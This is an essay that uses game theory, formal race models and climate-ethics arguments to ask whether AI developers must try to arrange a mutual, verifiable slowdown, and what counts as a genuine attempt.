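Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts. When a hare runs past one of them, he would rather have a share of the deer, but he should take the hare if he expects the others to leave. The economist Amartya Sen gave this kind of situation its usual name, the assurance game, in 1967. Each party does best by cooperating if the others do and by not cooperating if they don't, so general cooperation and general non-cooperation are both stable.

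In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate than that neither does. Trust does not solve this problem, because a hunter with these incentives would chase the hare even if he were sure that everyone else would keep hunting the stag.

Writers disagree about which game describes the AI race. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called it a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone could lose. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's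 dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

Axios's description fits both games. In an assurance game, too, everyone is better off if all cooperate, and anyone who cooperates alone loses. The games differ in whether A would still prefer to race if it knew that B had slowed down.

### How sure must A be?

Suppose A gives each of the four possible outcomes a value.

| | B slows down | B races |
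|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | *a* = 10 | *d* = 0 |
| **A races** | *c* = 8 | *b* = 4 |

Let *p* be the chance that B slows down. If A slows down, the average value of the result is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*. If A races, it is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Slowing down is therefore at least as good as racing when

*p*(*a* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*b* − *d*).

The left side is what A can expect to gain by slowing down if B does too. The right side is what it can expect to lose if B races. When *a* is greater than *c* and *b* is greater than *d*, as in an assurance game, the condition becomes

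*p* ≥ (*b* − *d*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)).

With the values in the table, the threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or two thirds. So A should slow down if it thinks B is 70 per cent likely to do the same, but race if it puts the likelihood at 60 per cent.

If *c* is 12 instead, A's best outcome is racing while B slows down. Racing is then better for A by 2 if B slows down and by 4 if B races, so no value of *p* makes slowing down the better choice. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, provided B's values are similar.

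The threshold also depends on how bad it is to slow down alone. If *d* is 3 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third. A might therefore have a duty to delay one release even if its evidence about B would not justify stopping for a year.

The values can measure A's profit or the moral importance of the outcomes. If they measure profit, *c* might be 12, because A could sell a better model while B waited. If they measure moral importance, *c* might be only 8, because A's racing would still endanger the public. The same race would then be a prisoner's dilemma in terms of profit but an assurance game in moral terms.

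A's duty depends on the moral values. If A says it would race even if B slowed down, because that would be more profitable, it is only reporting its own unwillingness, which is not an excuse under Goodin's argument. But *p* depends on B's motives. If B cares only about profit, and the profits form a prisoner's dilemma, B will race however much it trusts A. Reassuring B would then not be enough, and a conscientious A would need to change B's incentives, for example by supporting penalties that apply to both companies.

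A developer may also assign moral values to the outcomes in a way that flatters itself. If A believes that the world is safest when A is far ahead, it will set *c* above *a* and conclude that it should race no matter what B does. B may believe the same about itself. Each could then sincerely see a moral prisoner's dilemma where an outsider would see an assurance game. Outsiders should therefore ask A to defend the values it assigns as well as its estimate of B.

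### Why an offer needs less assurance

Besides slowing down or racing unconditionally, A can tell B that it will slow down if B does. If B refuses, A keeps racing and the result is *b*, not *d*. A loses only *k* by making the offer.

Suppose the offer raises the chance of a mutual slowdown by *x*. Each mutual slowdown replaces a mutual race, which improves the outcome by *a* − *b*, so the average gain is *x*(*a* − *b*). The offer is worth making if

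*x* > *k* / (*a* − *b*).

If *k* is 0.3, this is 0.3 / 6, or 5 per cent. A should slow down unconditionally only if B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, but it should make the offer if doing so adds more than five percentage points to the chance of a mutual slowdown. So even when A doubts B enough to justify racing, those doubts may be far too weak to justify not making the offer.

This gives Hobbes's "hope" a rough measure. A's hope can be too small, for instance if B rejected the same offer last month and nothing has changed. But A doesn't need an exact estimate to know that a serious first offer to a rival has more than a negligible chance of being accepted.

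People don't have a duty to do everything that is worth doing on average, but the calculation supports a duty here because the danger falls on other people and A loses little by making the offer. Björnsson's duty to show readiness and Collins's duty to take steps towards organising depend on similar conditions.

The calculation also assumes that A's slowdown begins only when B's does, and that A can tell whether B has slowed down. If B can accept the offer and keep racing in secret, A could still end up with *d*.

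### When there are several rivals

Suppose A has five rivals and a slowdown works only if all of them join. If each rival decides independently and has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all five agree 59 per cent of the time. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so A should not slow down unconditionally, even though each rival is very likely to agree. If each has a 70 per cent chance, all five agree only 17 per cent of the time. To reach two thirds, A would have to be about 92 per cent sure that each rival would agree.

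Offers can still be worthwhile. If an offer from A raised each rival's probability of agreeing from 0.7 to 0.75, the chance that all would agree would rise from 17 to 24 per cent. That is a rise of seven points, and A needs only five. But if the offer raised each probability from 0.3 to 0.35, the joint chance would stay below 1 per cent. In that case, A might do better to approach one rival first or to ask a government to bring them all together.

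The rivals' choices will probably be correlated, since they read the same research and watch one another. Suppose all five would agree if a shared method of checking worked, and none would agree otherwise. If the method has a 70 per cent chance of working, each rival still has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, but the chance that all five agree is also 70 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if they chose independently. A could also use its effort better by working on the method, since that could change all five decisions at once.

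Correlation between rivals' choices can slightly lower the chance of success if a slowdown can work without one of the five. If each rival agrees with probability 0.9 and they choose independently, at least four agree 92 per cent of the time. If their choices are perfectly correlated, this falls to 90 per cent, because all five refuse in the remaining cases. Rivals' choices can also be negatively correlated. If each hopes to be the only one left racing, every agreement by one rival makes refusal more attractive to the next. In an extreme case, exactly one of the five always refuses, and each is equally likely to do so. Each rival then agrees 80 per cent of the time, but the five never all agree. An offer that takes effect only when everyone has accepted would weaken the motive to hold out, because a rival that refused would leave the others racing too.

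### Willingness, compliance and detection

When A says it cannot rely on B, it may doubt that B will agree, that B will comply after agreeing, or that anyone would notice if B cheated. These doubts have different remedies, so A should say which it has.

Seeking B's cooperation can reduce A's doubt about B's willingness more than its other doubts, because A can ask B directly. B may lie, or may not know what its board would accept, but a specific offer presses B to give reasons or propose other terms. Even a refusal helps A, since it shows what would have to change for B to agree.

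Doubt about compliance is harder to remove by talking. B might sign in good faith and then break the agreement when its investors become impatient. A can propose terms that make this less likely, such as short stages in which each company takes its next step only after the other has completed the last one. For firmer assurance, they may need something like Hobbes's common power, such as a law or an enforceable contract, which A can ask for but cannot create alone.

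A can reduce doubt about detection by opening its own work to inspection, which doesn't require B's agreement. This reassures B about A, but A still cannot inspect B's work. A therefore has to persuade B to accept similar checks or rely on evidence that B does not control, such as records of B's computer chip purchases.

Better detection changes the threshold as well as the estimate of *p*. If A would notice cheating early and could return to racing before it fell far behind, *d* might be 3 instead of 0, which lowers the threshold from two thirds to one third. If others would also notice A's cheating, A would gain less by racing in secret, and lowering *c* to 5 would reduce the threshold further, to one sixth. Companies that can watch each other need much less trust. But when neither can watch the other, a developer that has offered no checks is relying in part on doubt it could have reduced.

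### Does slowing down alone help the reckless?

The competitive plea implies that *d* is very low, because a careless rival would take the lead. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) reports a version of this argument from the blogger Scott Alexander, that pressure to slow down would mostly affect the United States and the companies friendliest to safety, so less careful developers would reach powerful AI first. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a similar argument and disputes it.

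The argument has force. If B's lead would be dangerous enough to make *d* −6, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. The argument also explains why a well-meaning developer might keep racing while hoping for a slowdown.

Grace replies that people who make this argument often assume the wrong game. In her arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons takes ten units from the other, so building is better whatever the other player does. Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that any building destroys everything. If both players hold back, each still gets 0. On average, a player who builds alone gets −1, players who both build get −6 each, and a player who holds back while the other builds gets −10. Each player now does best by copying the other. By the threshold formula, a player should hold back if she is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will.

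If Grace's other figures stay the same, the game is an assurance game when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it neither player should build, whatever the other does. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact percentages mean little. But they show that whether to race depends on the size of the shared danger as well as on whether a rival is reckless.

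Grace also questions whether a slower developer loses everything it cares about. In one of her spreadsheet models, AI that does not share human aims has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Developer A's rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely than A to misuse a victory. If A put all its effort into safety, its chance of finishing first would fall from 50 per cent to zero. In the model, A should still do this, because half the benefit of its safety work would reach the rival, and a safer rival winning would be better than A winning unsafely. This result depends on the rival using A's research. Grace concedes that her models are probably not very good, and claims only that the right speed is far from obvious.

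Katzke and Futerman raise a different objection to the usual case for an American race, which assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make a race more likely to end in a war between great powers, a loss of control over the AI, or damage to liberal democracy. If so, *b* is lower than racers suppose. With *b* at 1 and the other values as in the table, the threshold falls from two thirds to one third. A defender of racing could answer that the same dangers also lower *d*, since somebody would still be racing if only one side slowed down.

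These replies show that the case against A slowing down alone depends on estimates of *b* and *d*, which A has an interest in skewing. They don't show that A should slow down alone. Even if the case against doing so is sound, it gives A no reason to withhold a conditional offer.

### What formal models of the race assume and find

In the best-known early model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in a journal in 2016, competing teams trade safety for speed. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger because it encourages teams to skimp on safety. Models from 2025 and 2026 add detail on why the parties race and when they would stop.

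Some models of the race make racing almost inevitable by how they define success. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Pausing alone therefore always makes a side less secure, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. But this measure leaves out the chance that the technology harms both sides. Anyone who thinks that chance is large can reject the conclusion without disputing the mathematics.

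*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes the shared danger in its model. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of going faster, both tend to accelerate. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model, exactly one country always develops artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army), so the model can be used to compare a slower race with a faster one, but not with a decision by both countries to stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, similarly finds that adding a risk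 that accumulates over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, separate the two comparisons in the threshold formula. In their model, two states each pause or race towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. The main variable is how bad that catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely. Both states race when this value is low and pause when it is high. Values in between can produce a "trust" world, where each state would pause if the other did. There is also a lopsided world in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up.

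The trust world can be large. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner gets everything, and a small lead in capability counts for a lot. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, each state should answer a pause with a pause once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It should pause against a racing rival only when that ratio reaches about 8.9. Combining their payoffs with the threshold formula shows that, between those points, a state needs less assurance as the ratio rises. At a ratio of 2, it should pause if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will, and at a ratio of 4, 31 per cent is enough.

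Roussel and colleagues list several limits of their model, including that states choose only once and cannot pick a middle course. The paper had not been through peer review, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That is a reason to check the inputs, especially the 15 per cent risk, but the formulas follow from the stated assumptions.

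Choosing repeatedly can change what the parties stand to gain from cooperating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which unsafe development earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Without any risk of disaster, two unsafe players would average 68 points each and two safe players 59. But unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything, and once that risk passes about 13 per cent, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones. A developer that looks only at the next release could therefore miss the benefit of a mutual slowdown.

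Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study companies that react to each other over time. In one, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop only if its rival stops too. If each firm knows that its rival is rational and can immediately see it stop, both will stop by a definite point. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing.

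Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Once monitoring is fast enough, the temptation disappears. Partial openness could therefore fail to help even if full openness would work.

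*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it. Firms with equally advanced technology are "pacing" when they keep in step with safety research. If the risk from racing is low, permanent pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by abandoning it. If the risk is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. If it is high, pacing remains an equilibrium but constant racing does not.

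Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development. The middle range runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, it runs from 0.5 to 1. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh with these values and a risk of 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then races again. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. By the paper's formula, two level firms that paced together permanently would each earn 0.40. Compared with racing, the short solo slowdown in this example lowers the firm's profit by about 1.5 per cent, while lasting cooperation would raise profits by about 16 per cent.

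The firms in that model care only about their profits, which a disaster would end. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. So in the middle and upper ranges, a developer cannot claim that its shareholders' interests make cooperation impossible. But if safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader may race for ever, even at a level of risk that could otherwise sustain pacing. This suggests that a slowdown becomes harder to arrange the longer the parties wait.

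Hidden progress also makes pacing harder. If firms can see each other's models only after release, a cheater can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about knowing too much does not necessarily conflict with this suggestion, because the teams they modelled learned how far their rivals had got, not whether they had broken an agreement.

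Nearly all these models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states could be racing too. Like Fudenberg and Koh, it treats the speed at which people learn to make AI safe as fixed, although developers can change that speed by spending more on safety. A cannot learn from any of these models what B will do. But when the shared danger in a model is large enough, there is usually a range of conditions in which A would want to slow down if B did, and in that range A's doubts about B are a reason to seek assurance.

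### What an attempt can cost

The 5 per cent figure assumes that A loses little by making an offer, which is not always true. To convince B, A may have to disclose what it plans to train, when, and with how much computing power. B could then reject the offer and use the information. If A's resulting loss brought *k* to 3, the offer would have to raise the chance of a mutual slowdown by more than 50 percentage points.

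Disclosure can also create legal trouble. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists sharing commercially sensitive information as one way that cooperation between AI companies might raise competition law concerns. He adds that fear of legal action may deter companies from cooperating, even if the fear is mistaken.

A successful attempt could produce a bad agreement. A and B might limit the size of training runs and then put the same effort into methods the limit does not cover. They might slow down while C, which is less careful, overtakes them. Or they might use the agreement to protect themselves from new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms, and a private agreement could do the same. A government might also delay a stronger law because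 the companies appeared to have solved the problem.

Success is worth less if it produces such an agreement. If the agreement is worth 5 to A instead of 10, an offer that gives up 0.3 in value has to raise the chance of agreement by more than 30 percentage points, rather than 5. If it is worth less than 4, the public would be better off if the talks failed.

A can avoid some of these drawbacks by making a different kind of attempt. It can publish the conditions on which it would slow down without revealing its research plans, or give sensitive details to an independent evaluator instead of to B. It can also propose a short trial before a long agreement. If one of these steps had few drawbacks and a fair chance of helping, A cannot excuse its silence by pointing to the drawbacks of a more ambitious offer.

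## What must a developer do to have tried?

If A has to attempt a mutual slowdown, it needs to know what counts as an attempt. In a similar debate, philosophers who write about climate change disagree about whether someone who contributes to a shared harm should cut back alone or work for an agreement that limits everyone.

### Cutting back or organising

Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, discusses herders who share a pasture. Suppose 100 animals graze there. A herder who adds one more keeps the whole gain, which Johnson counts as 1, but bears only about a hundredth of the damage. A herder who removes an animal loses 1 and gets back about a hundredth of that. Other herders may also use the grass she leaves.

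Johnson argues that a herder need not keep, alone, to the number of animals that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, though many people think she should. In his view, the only point of cutting back is to save the pasture, and one herder's restraint has no reasonable chance of doing so, so nobody has to "beggar herself without purpose". Each herder should instead work for a collective agreement, usually a law or a treaty, and obey it once it exists.

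Johnson argues that organising is easier than lone restraint, even though herders could leave either to others. Other herders can't use up one herder's organising efforts the way their animals can eat the grass she saves. An organiser can also explain the danger and propose rules, while a herder who only shrinks her herd communicates almost nothing. Since someone must go first, she should not wait for the others.

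Marion Hourdequin replied in 2010 that people who want a political solution to climate change should also reduce their own emissions. One of her reasons is integrity, which she says "recommends congruence between one's actions and positions". In *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2018), Hedberg quotes this passage, defends a version of her argument, and compares the wasteful climate campaigner to a plantation owner who calls for abolition while keeping slaves.

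Her other reason is influence, since people doubt the sincerity of a politician who supports environmental laws but lives lavishly. Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, adds that cutting emissions alone can make a collective problem easier to solve, because people cooperate more easily when they trust others to reciprocate.

The two philosophers later moved closer. Johnson had already granted that an organiser may need to cut back to convince others of her sincerity. In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), he accepted that people must also make limited cuts to support their main duty, which is to organise. He still denied that anyone must cut back to a level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much one person's restraint leads others to change.

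Johnson would ask developer A to propose a mutual slowdown and keep to it once its rivals joined, but not to give up its position beforehand. Hourdequin would ask for the same, plus some restraint in the meantime, such as delaying a release. A might reply that it must stay near the front of the race to have any influence over B. Hedberg allows a similar exception for Al Gore, who may fly around the country to promote awareness of climate change because the flights serve that cause, but the exception doesn't cover joyrides. A's need for influence would likewise excuse only as much racing as that influence requires.

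The AI race also differs from the pasture in a way that favours Hourdequin. Johnson assumes that no single herd could ruin the pasture, and he sets aside cases where one could. He agrees that a murderer must stop even if other murderers carry on, because each murder has its own victim. If A's next model could cause a disaster by itself, A is more like the murderer than a herder. A could answer that if it stopped, the public would face a worse danger from B. That may be a good reason for A to continue, but it doesn't justify neglecting the safety of its own models.

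### Six tests for a genuine attempt

Johnson calls the duty to organise an imperfect duty, because nobody can specify exactly how much time and effort it requires. English contract law sets a low standard for companies that have promised each other to negotiate in good faith. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's note *What do you have to do if your agreement includes an obligation* (2023), they need only avoid conduct that reasonable and honest people would regard as commercially unacceptable. That may be enough when two companies are bargaining over their own money, but it is too little when the public bears the danger, because A could meet the standard without ever proposing a slowdown.

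The six tests below combine the philosophical arguments about readiness with rulings on duties of conduct, such as *US – Shrimp*. None of those sources presents them as a list. All the examples are invented.

First, the offer must state what A would do and on what condition. B can't accept an offer that has no terms, and a vague condition would let A decide later that B had not met it. A meets this requirement if it offers not to train any model with more than twice the computing power it used for its largest one, for twelve months after B accepts the same limit. Saying only that it would welcome a more careful pace across the industry is not enough.

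An offer with precise terms can still be a sham if A knows B will reject it. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice said that negotiations are not meaningful when a party insists on its own position and will not consider changing it. So if B says it could accept eight months instead of twelve, A should explain why eight is too short or suggest another figure. Withdrawing the offer instead would suggest that A never wanted an agreement.

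The second test is whether the offer reaches the parties whose agreement is needed, since nobody else can accept it. If the slowdown requires B and C, A passes by writing to both, or by publishing an offer that names them and includes instructions for responding. A fails if it only has its chief executive tell a conference audience that slowing down would be wise, or only signs a pact with a laboratory that is years behind. If A's lawyers advise that direct talks might break competition law, A can ask a government to convene the talks or pass on the offer.

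Third, B must be able to check whether A is keeping to the terms, because otherwise B would have to trust a rival with a strong motive to cheat. A would meet this condition if it let an independent inspector examine its records of computer use and tell B whether it had stayed within the limit. A promise to train no "dangerous" models would not be enough if A reserved the right to decide which models are dangerous. The checks need not be perfect, but A should accept whatever checks it asks B to accept.

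Under the fourth test, A can't fairly plead an obstacle that it could have removed but chose to leave in place. Suppose A has promised an investor that it will release a new model by March. It passes if it asks the investor to waive the deadline if there is a mutual slowdown. A fails if it says competition law prevents an agreement but has never asked a lawyer or the authorities which kinds of agreement would be legal, even if the law later turns out to be a real obstacle.

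Fifth, A must not work against an agreement while asking for one. Johnson does not expect companies to make costly sacrifices voluntarily, but he condemns firms that "actively oppose collective agreements" that would also bind their competitors. A fails if it publicly offers to limit training while paying lobbyists to defeat a law that would impose the same limit on everyone. It could still pass if it opposed a particular bill but proposed amendments that would fix the bill's faults and keep the limit.

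It is harder to say whether racing during the talks counts as working against them. If it did, A could count as having tried only by slowing down alone, and a conditional offer would be pointless. A may therefore keep up with B while they negotiate. But if A uses the talks to distract B while it builds a larger lead, it gives B a good reason to walk away.

The last test is whether A renews its offer when circumstances change, because a refusal shows only what B wanted at the time. If one of B's models causes a serious accident a year after B refuses, A passes by contacting B again, perhaps with terms that address the cause of the accident. A would fail if it kept citing the old refusal after B had replaced its management and engineers had solved the checking problem that worried B. A doesn't have to send the same proposal every week, just as the prisoner in *Boomer* did not have to repeat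 complaints that had always been futile.

A developer could fall short on one test and still have made a real attempt. For instance, A might propose a limit that nobody yet knows how to check. But A would not have made a real attempt if it never approached the rivals whose agreement it needed, or if it secretly tried to defeat the agreement, even if it did well on the other tests.

### What makes the duty stronger or weaker

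Johnson bases the duty to organise on a general obligation to promote the common good, which bystanders have too. Kahn's *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* adds a more specific basis, which is that people who do risky things, such as putting on a firework display, must take reasonable precautions against harming others. Kahn argues that seeking an agreement is such a precaution for herders whose animals might together ruin the pasture. By this reasoning, A owes more effort than a university or charity that also wants a slowdown, because A's own models add to the danger.

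Kahn thinks that how much effort is reasonable depends on how serious and likely the harm is, how much sacrifice the effort involves and how likely it is to succeed. If the pasture can easily support the present herds, nobody has to organise anything. Likewise, if the worst result of the race were a few more unreliable chatbots, A would have little duty to seek a slowdown. But if the race could kill many people, A should make a considerable effort even if a disaster is unlikely.

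A low chance of success weakens the duty but need not remove it. Kahn cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's argument that a small chance of making a large difference can be as good a reason to act as the certainty of making a small one. For example, an offer with a 2 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives saves 20 on average. The chance may also be higher than A assumes, because few companies can train the most capable models and, as Kahn notes, one person's proposal can make a significant difference in a small group.

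A's influence matters because it affects that chance. In *Environmental Ethics and Confucius*, an interview with Marshall, Hourdequin says that Confucius had tremendous faith in the power of individuals, particularly leaders, to change a society's moral tone. A more practical reason to expect more of a leader is that if A is ahead and offers to wait, B loses one of its main reasons for hurrying. The same offer from a company three years behind would do much less to reduce the pressure on B.

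But a follower can matter too. If A is only a month behind B, B may keep racing because it fears A, and A's offer could remove that fear. So A's influence depends less on its rank than on how much its pace affects the others. A distant follower might do more good by supporting someone else's proposal than by drafting its own.

In *On Individual and Shared Obligations*, Björnsson says he thinks activists would typically hold a person at least somewhat to blame for doing nothing about a problem if she knew about it, was particularly well placed to help without much sacrifice and was not busy with something equally important. This description would closely fit A if A led the race, had warned the public about the danger and had never made an offer.

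The last consideration is what the developer stands to lose, and some losses count for more than others. Johnson imagines people throwing pebbles onto a pile that will eventually crush an innocent person, though no single pebble does any harm. He is inclined to excuse people who take part because a dictator threatens to imprison or kill them if they refuse, but not people who take part because the dictator pays them, since he thinks greed is no excuse. He admits that the line is often unclear, because some people may need the money to live.

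If making an offer would only lower A's profits, that does little to weaken the duty. A real danger of bankruptcy weakens it more, although a company's survival matters less than a person's. Harm to the public weakens it most, for example if the offer would reveal a method that helped a reckless developer overtake everyone.

### Is the duty too demanding?

The tests could require considerable work. A might have to design inspections, renegotiate contracts and watch for changes in its rivals' attitudes for years. Kahn accepts that starting a collective agreement takes a lot of time, and that people who try and fail will be worse off than those who never tried. She also accepts that some people can do less than others. A parent with young children, for example, may have more urgent obligations.

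She replies that the harm would also leave people much less able to live as they choose, so the victims need not accept "I was busy" as an excuse. This is a strong reply to a company that has the resources to race. If A has hundreds of people working on its next model, it can spare a few to work on a slowdown. A small developer with ten employees might do enough by answering proposals promptly and agreeing to inspections. Neither developer has to keep making approaches that are very unlikely to help.

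### Do executives owe their loyalty to shareholders?

A's executives may say that they manage other people's money and have no right to give up a lead. This objection is stronger against slowing down alone than against offering to slow down if rivals do too. Johnson doesn't expect firms to take on costly environmental plans voluntarily, because the competitive disadvantage might undermine them. A conditional offer is designed to avoid that disadvantage. Shareholders might even gain from a joint slowdown if a disaster would destroy the company's value.

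Sometimes a slowdown would still reduce A's profits, and the executives' loyalty to the company would conflict with the public's safety. But loyalty to an employer doesn't generally permit people to endanger others. A driver who speeds past a school can't defend himself by saying his employer wanted the parcels delivered sooner.

What the law allows executives to promise may vary, and they may need the board's approval before they promise anything. If they need approval, they should put a proposal to the board. If the board rejects it, A itself has refused, so the rejection may excuse the executives but not A.

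### Is a public offer just cheap talk?

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that do not bind the sender and that the sender loses nothing by sending. A developer that would never slow down could publish the same offer as one that would.

In the assurance game set out earlier, A gets 8 from racing if B slows down but only 4 if B races. A therefore gains by persuading B to slow down even if A has already decided to race, so B can't conclude from A's promise to slow down that A intends to keep it.

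The checks in the third test reduce this problem, because A gains little by lying if B would soon notice. A can also add commitments that an insincere developer would avoid. It might deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if inspectors found it had broken the limit. Or it might delay one release before B agrees to anything, which is the kind of restraint Hourdequin thinks can persuade others.

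Even an offer that requires no sacrifice from A can be useful if it is public and specific, because B can accept it. If A then invents new conditions or stops replying, everyone can see that A was bluffing. An offer that B has never answered is therefore weaker evidence of A's sincerity than one that A has started to carry out.

### What does a failed attempt earn?

Suppose A has passed every test and B has still refused. The case for accepting A's excuse is that A looked for a way out and found that escape depended on a rival who would not cooperate. Goodin would say that B's unwillingness excuses A from its part in the slowdown, because A was ready to do its part. The majority in *Bailey* was also prepared to count an honest offer to surrender. And A would have less reason to try if a failed attempt made no difference to how people judged it.

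The case against is that the public is no safer. A is still exposing people to danger, and its proposal to B does not mean they agreed to bear the risk. Johnson has a similar difficulty with the people who throw pebbles under threat. He finds it hard to call anyone blameless who knowingly takes part in killing an innocent person. He concludes that the threat of prison or death diminishes the throwers' responsibility without removing it. A, by contrast, may face only the loss of its position.

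Kahn's discussion suggests another reason for doubt. She considers the view that only herders who take more than a sustainable share contribute to the damage. On that view, each herder must cut back to a sustainable level if there is no agreement. Kahn doubts that a herder could work out a fair share alone, since one with a larger family might be entitled to more animals. Developer A would also struggle to say what its fair share of a safe pace was. But Kahn thinks the herders may keep grazing partly because they need the animals to feed and clothe their families, and a company has no such need to keep its place in a race.

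The better view is that a failed attempt answers only the objection to A's plea that A passed up a joint escape. It doesn't show that the harm A feared was grave enough, that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in to it, or that A wasn't to blame for starting the race. If A feared only lower profits, it had no excuse before it approached B, and B's refusal doesn't give it one.

### Risks that the race did not force A to take

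When A does have an excuse, it covers only what the pressure from B forced A to do. It helps to ask whether A could have avoided the loss it feared without taking the risk. Suppose A must release a model within six months to keep up with B. The model would take five months with full safety tests and four without them. If A skips the tests, B's pace is no excuse, because A had time to run them.

Now suppose the model would take seven months with the tests and six without. The race does put pressure on A to skip them, but A's excuse still depends on what it would lose by being a month late and what the tests might have found. If the tests were likely to reveal a way for the model to help terrorists make a weapon, A should accept the delay. A would need little excuse for skipping tests that only measured how often the model misquotes poems.

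Some risks have little to do with speed. B's refusal doesn't force A to hide an accident from the authorities, or to leave its models where thieves can easily copy them. The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal similarly accepted that France could fly Major Mafart to Paris for treatment, but not that it could keep him there afterwards. Kahn's idea of reasonable precautions leads to the same conclusion, because seeking an agreement is one precaution, and a developer that fails to get an agreement still owes the public the others.

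### If the rivals change their minds

A's excuse depends on B's refusal, so it lapses if B becomes willing to slow down. A can then avoid both the danger it feared and the harm it was causing. This doesn't make A's earlier racing blameworthy, because the escape was not open at the time. Likewise, the judges in *Mullally* criticised the driver for continuing to drive after she learned that the police had arrived, not for fleeing in the first place.

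The excuse should end when A learns that B is willing, or when a reasonable developer would have found out. If B publishes an acceptance and A's managers avoid reading it, they can't plead ignorance. A may need a few weeks to settle the details and arrange inspections, and it doesn't have to accept whatever B proposes, but B's earlier refusal no longer excuses A for continuing to race.

Once both companies have agreed and the checks are working, A's obligation is stricter than its duty to try. Johnson thinks people must keep to an effective agreement even if they suspect that a few others are cheating, because breaking it takes advantage of everyone who complies. A could start racing again only if it had good evidence, not just a rumour, that B had broken the limit.

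B might also change its mind again and refuse. If B does so for its own reasons, A may regain its excuse. But A can't rely on the new refusal in the same way if A helped cause it by delaying the talks until B lost patience.

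## Has a mutual slowdown been open to developers in fact?

In 2026 several developers began discussing a mutual slowdown in public. More than a thousand employees asked the U.S. government to help make one possible, rival chief executives endorsed the idea, and two of the companies paused some of their own work. Yet at the end of November, the head of one of those companies was still asking Congress to impose a limit.

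### What developers promised and did

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it weakened that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change in effect allowed Anthropic to cite competition under its own rules as a reason not to pause.

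In June, Anthropic's research institute said in an essay that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The essay added that a credible pause would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to take part, and rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would decide.

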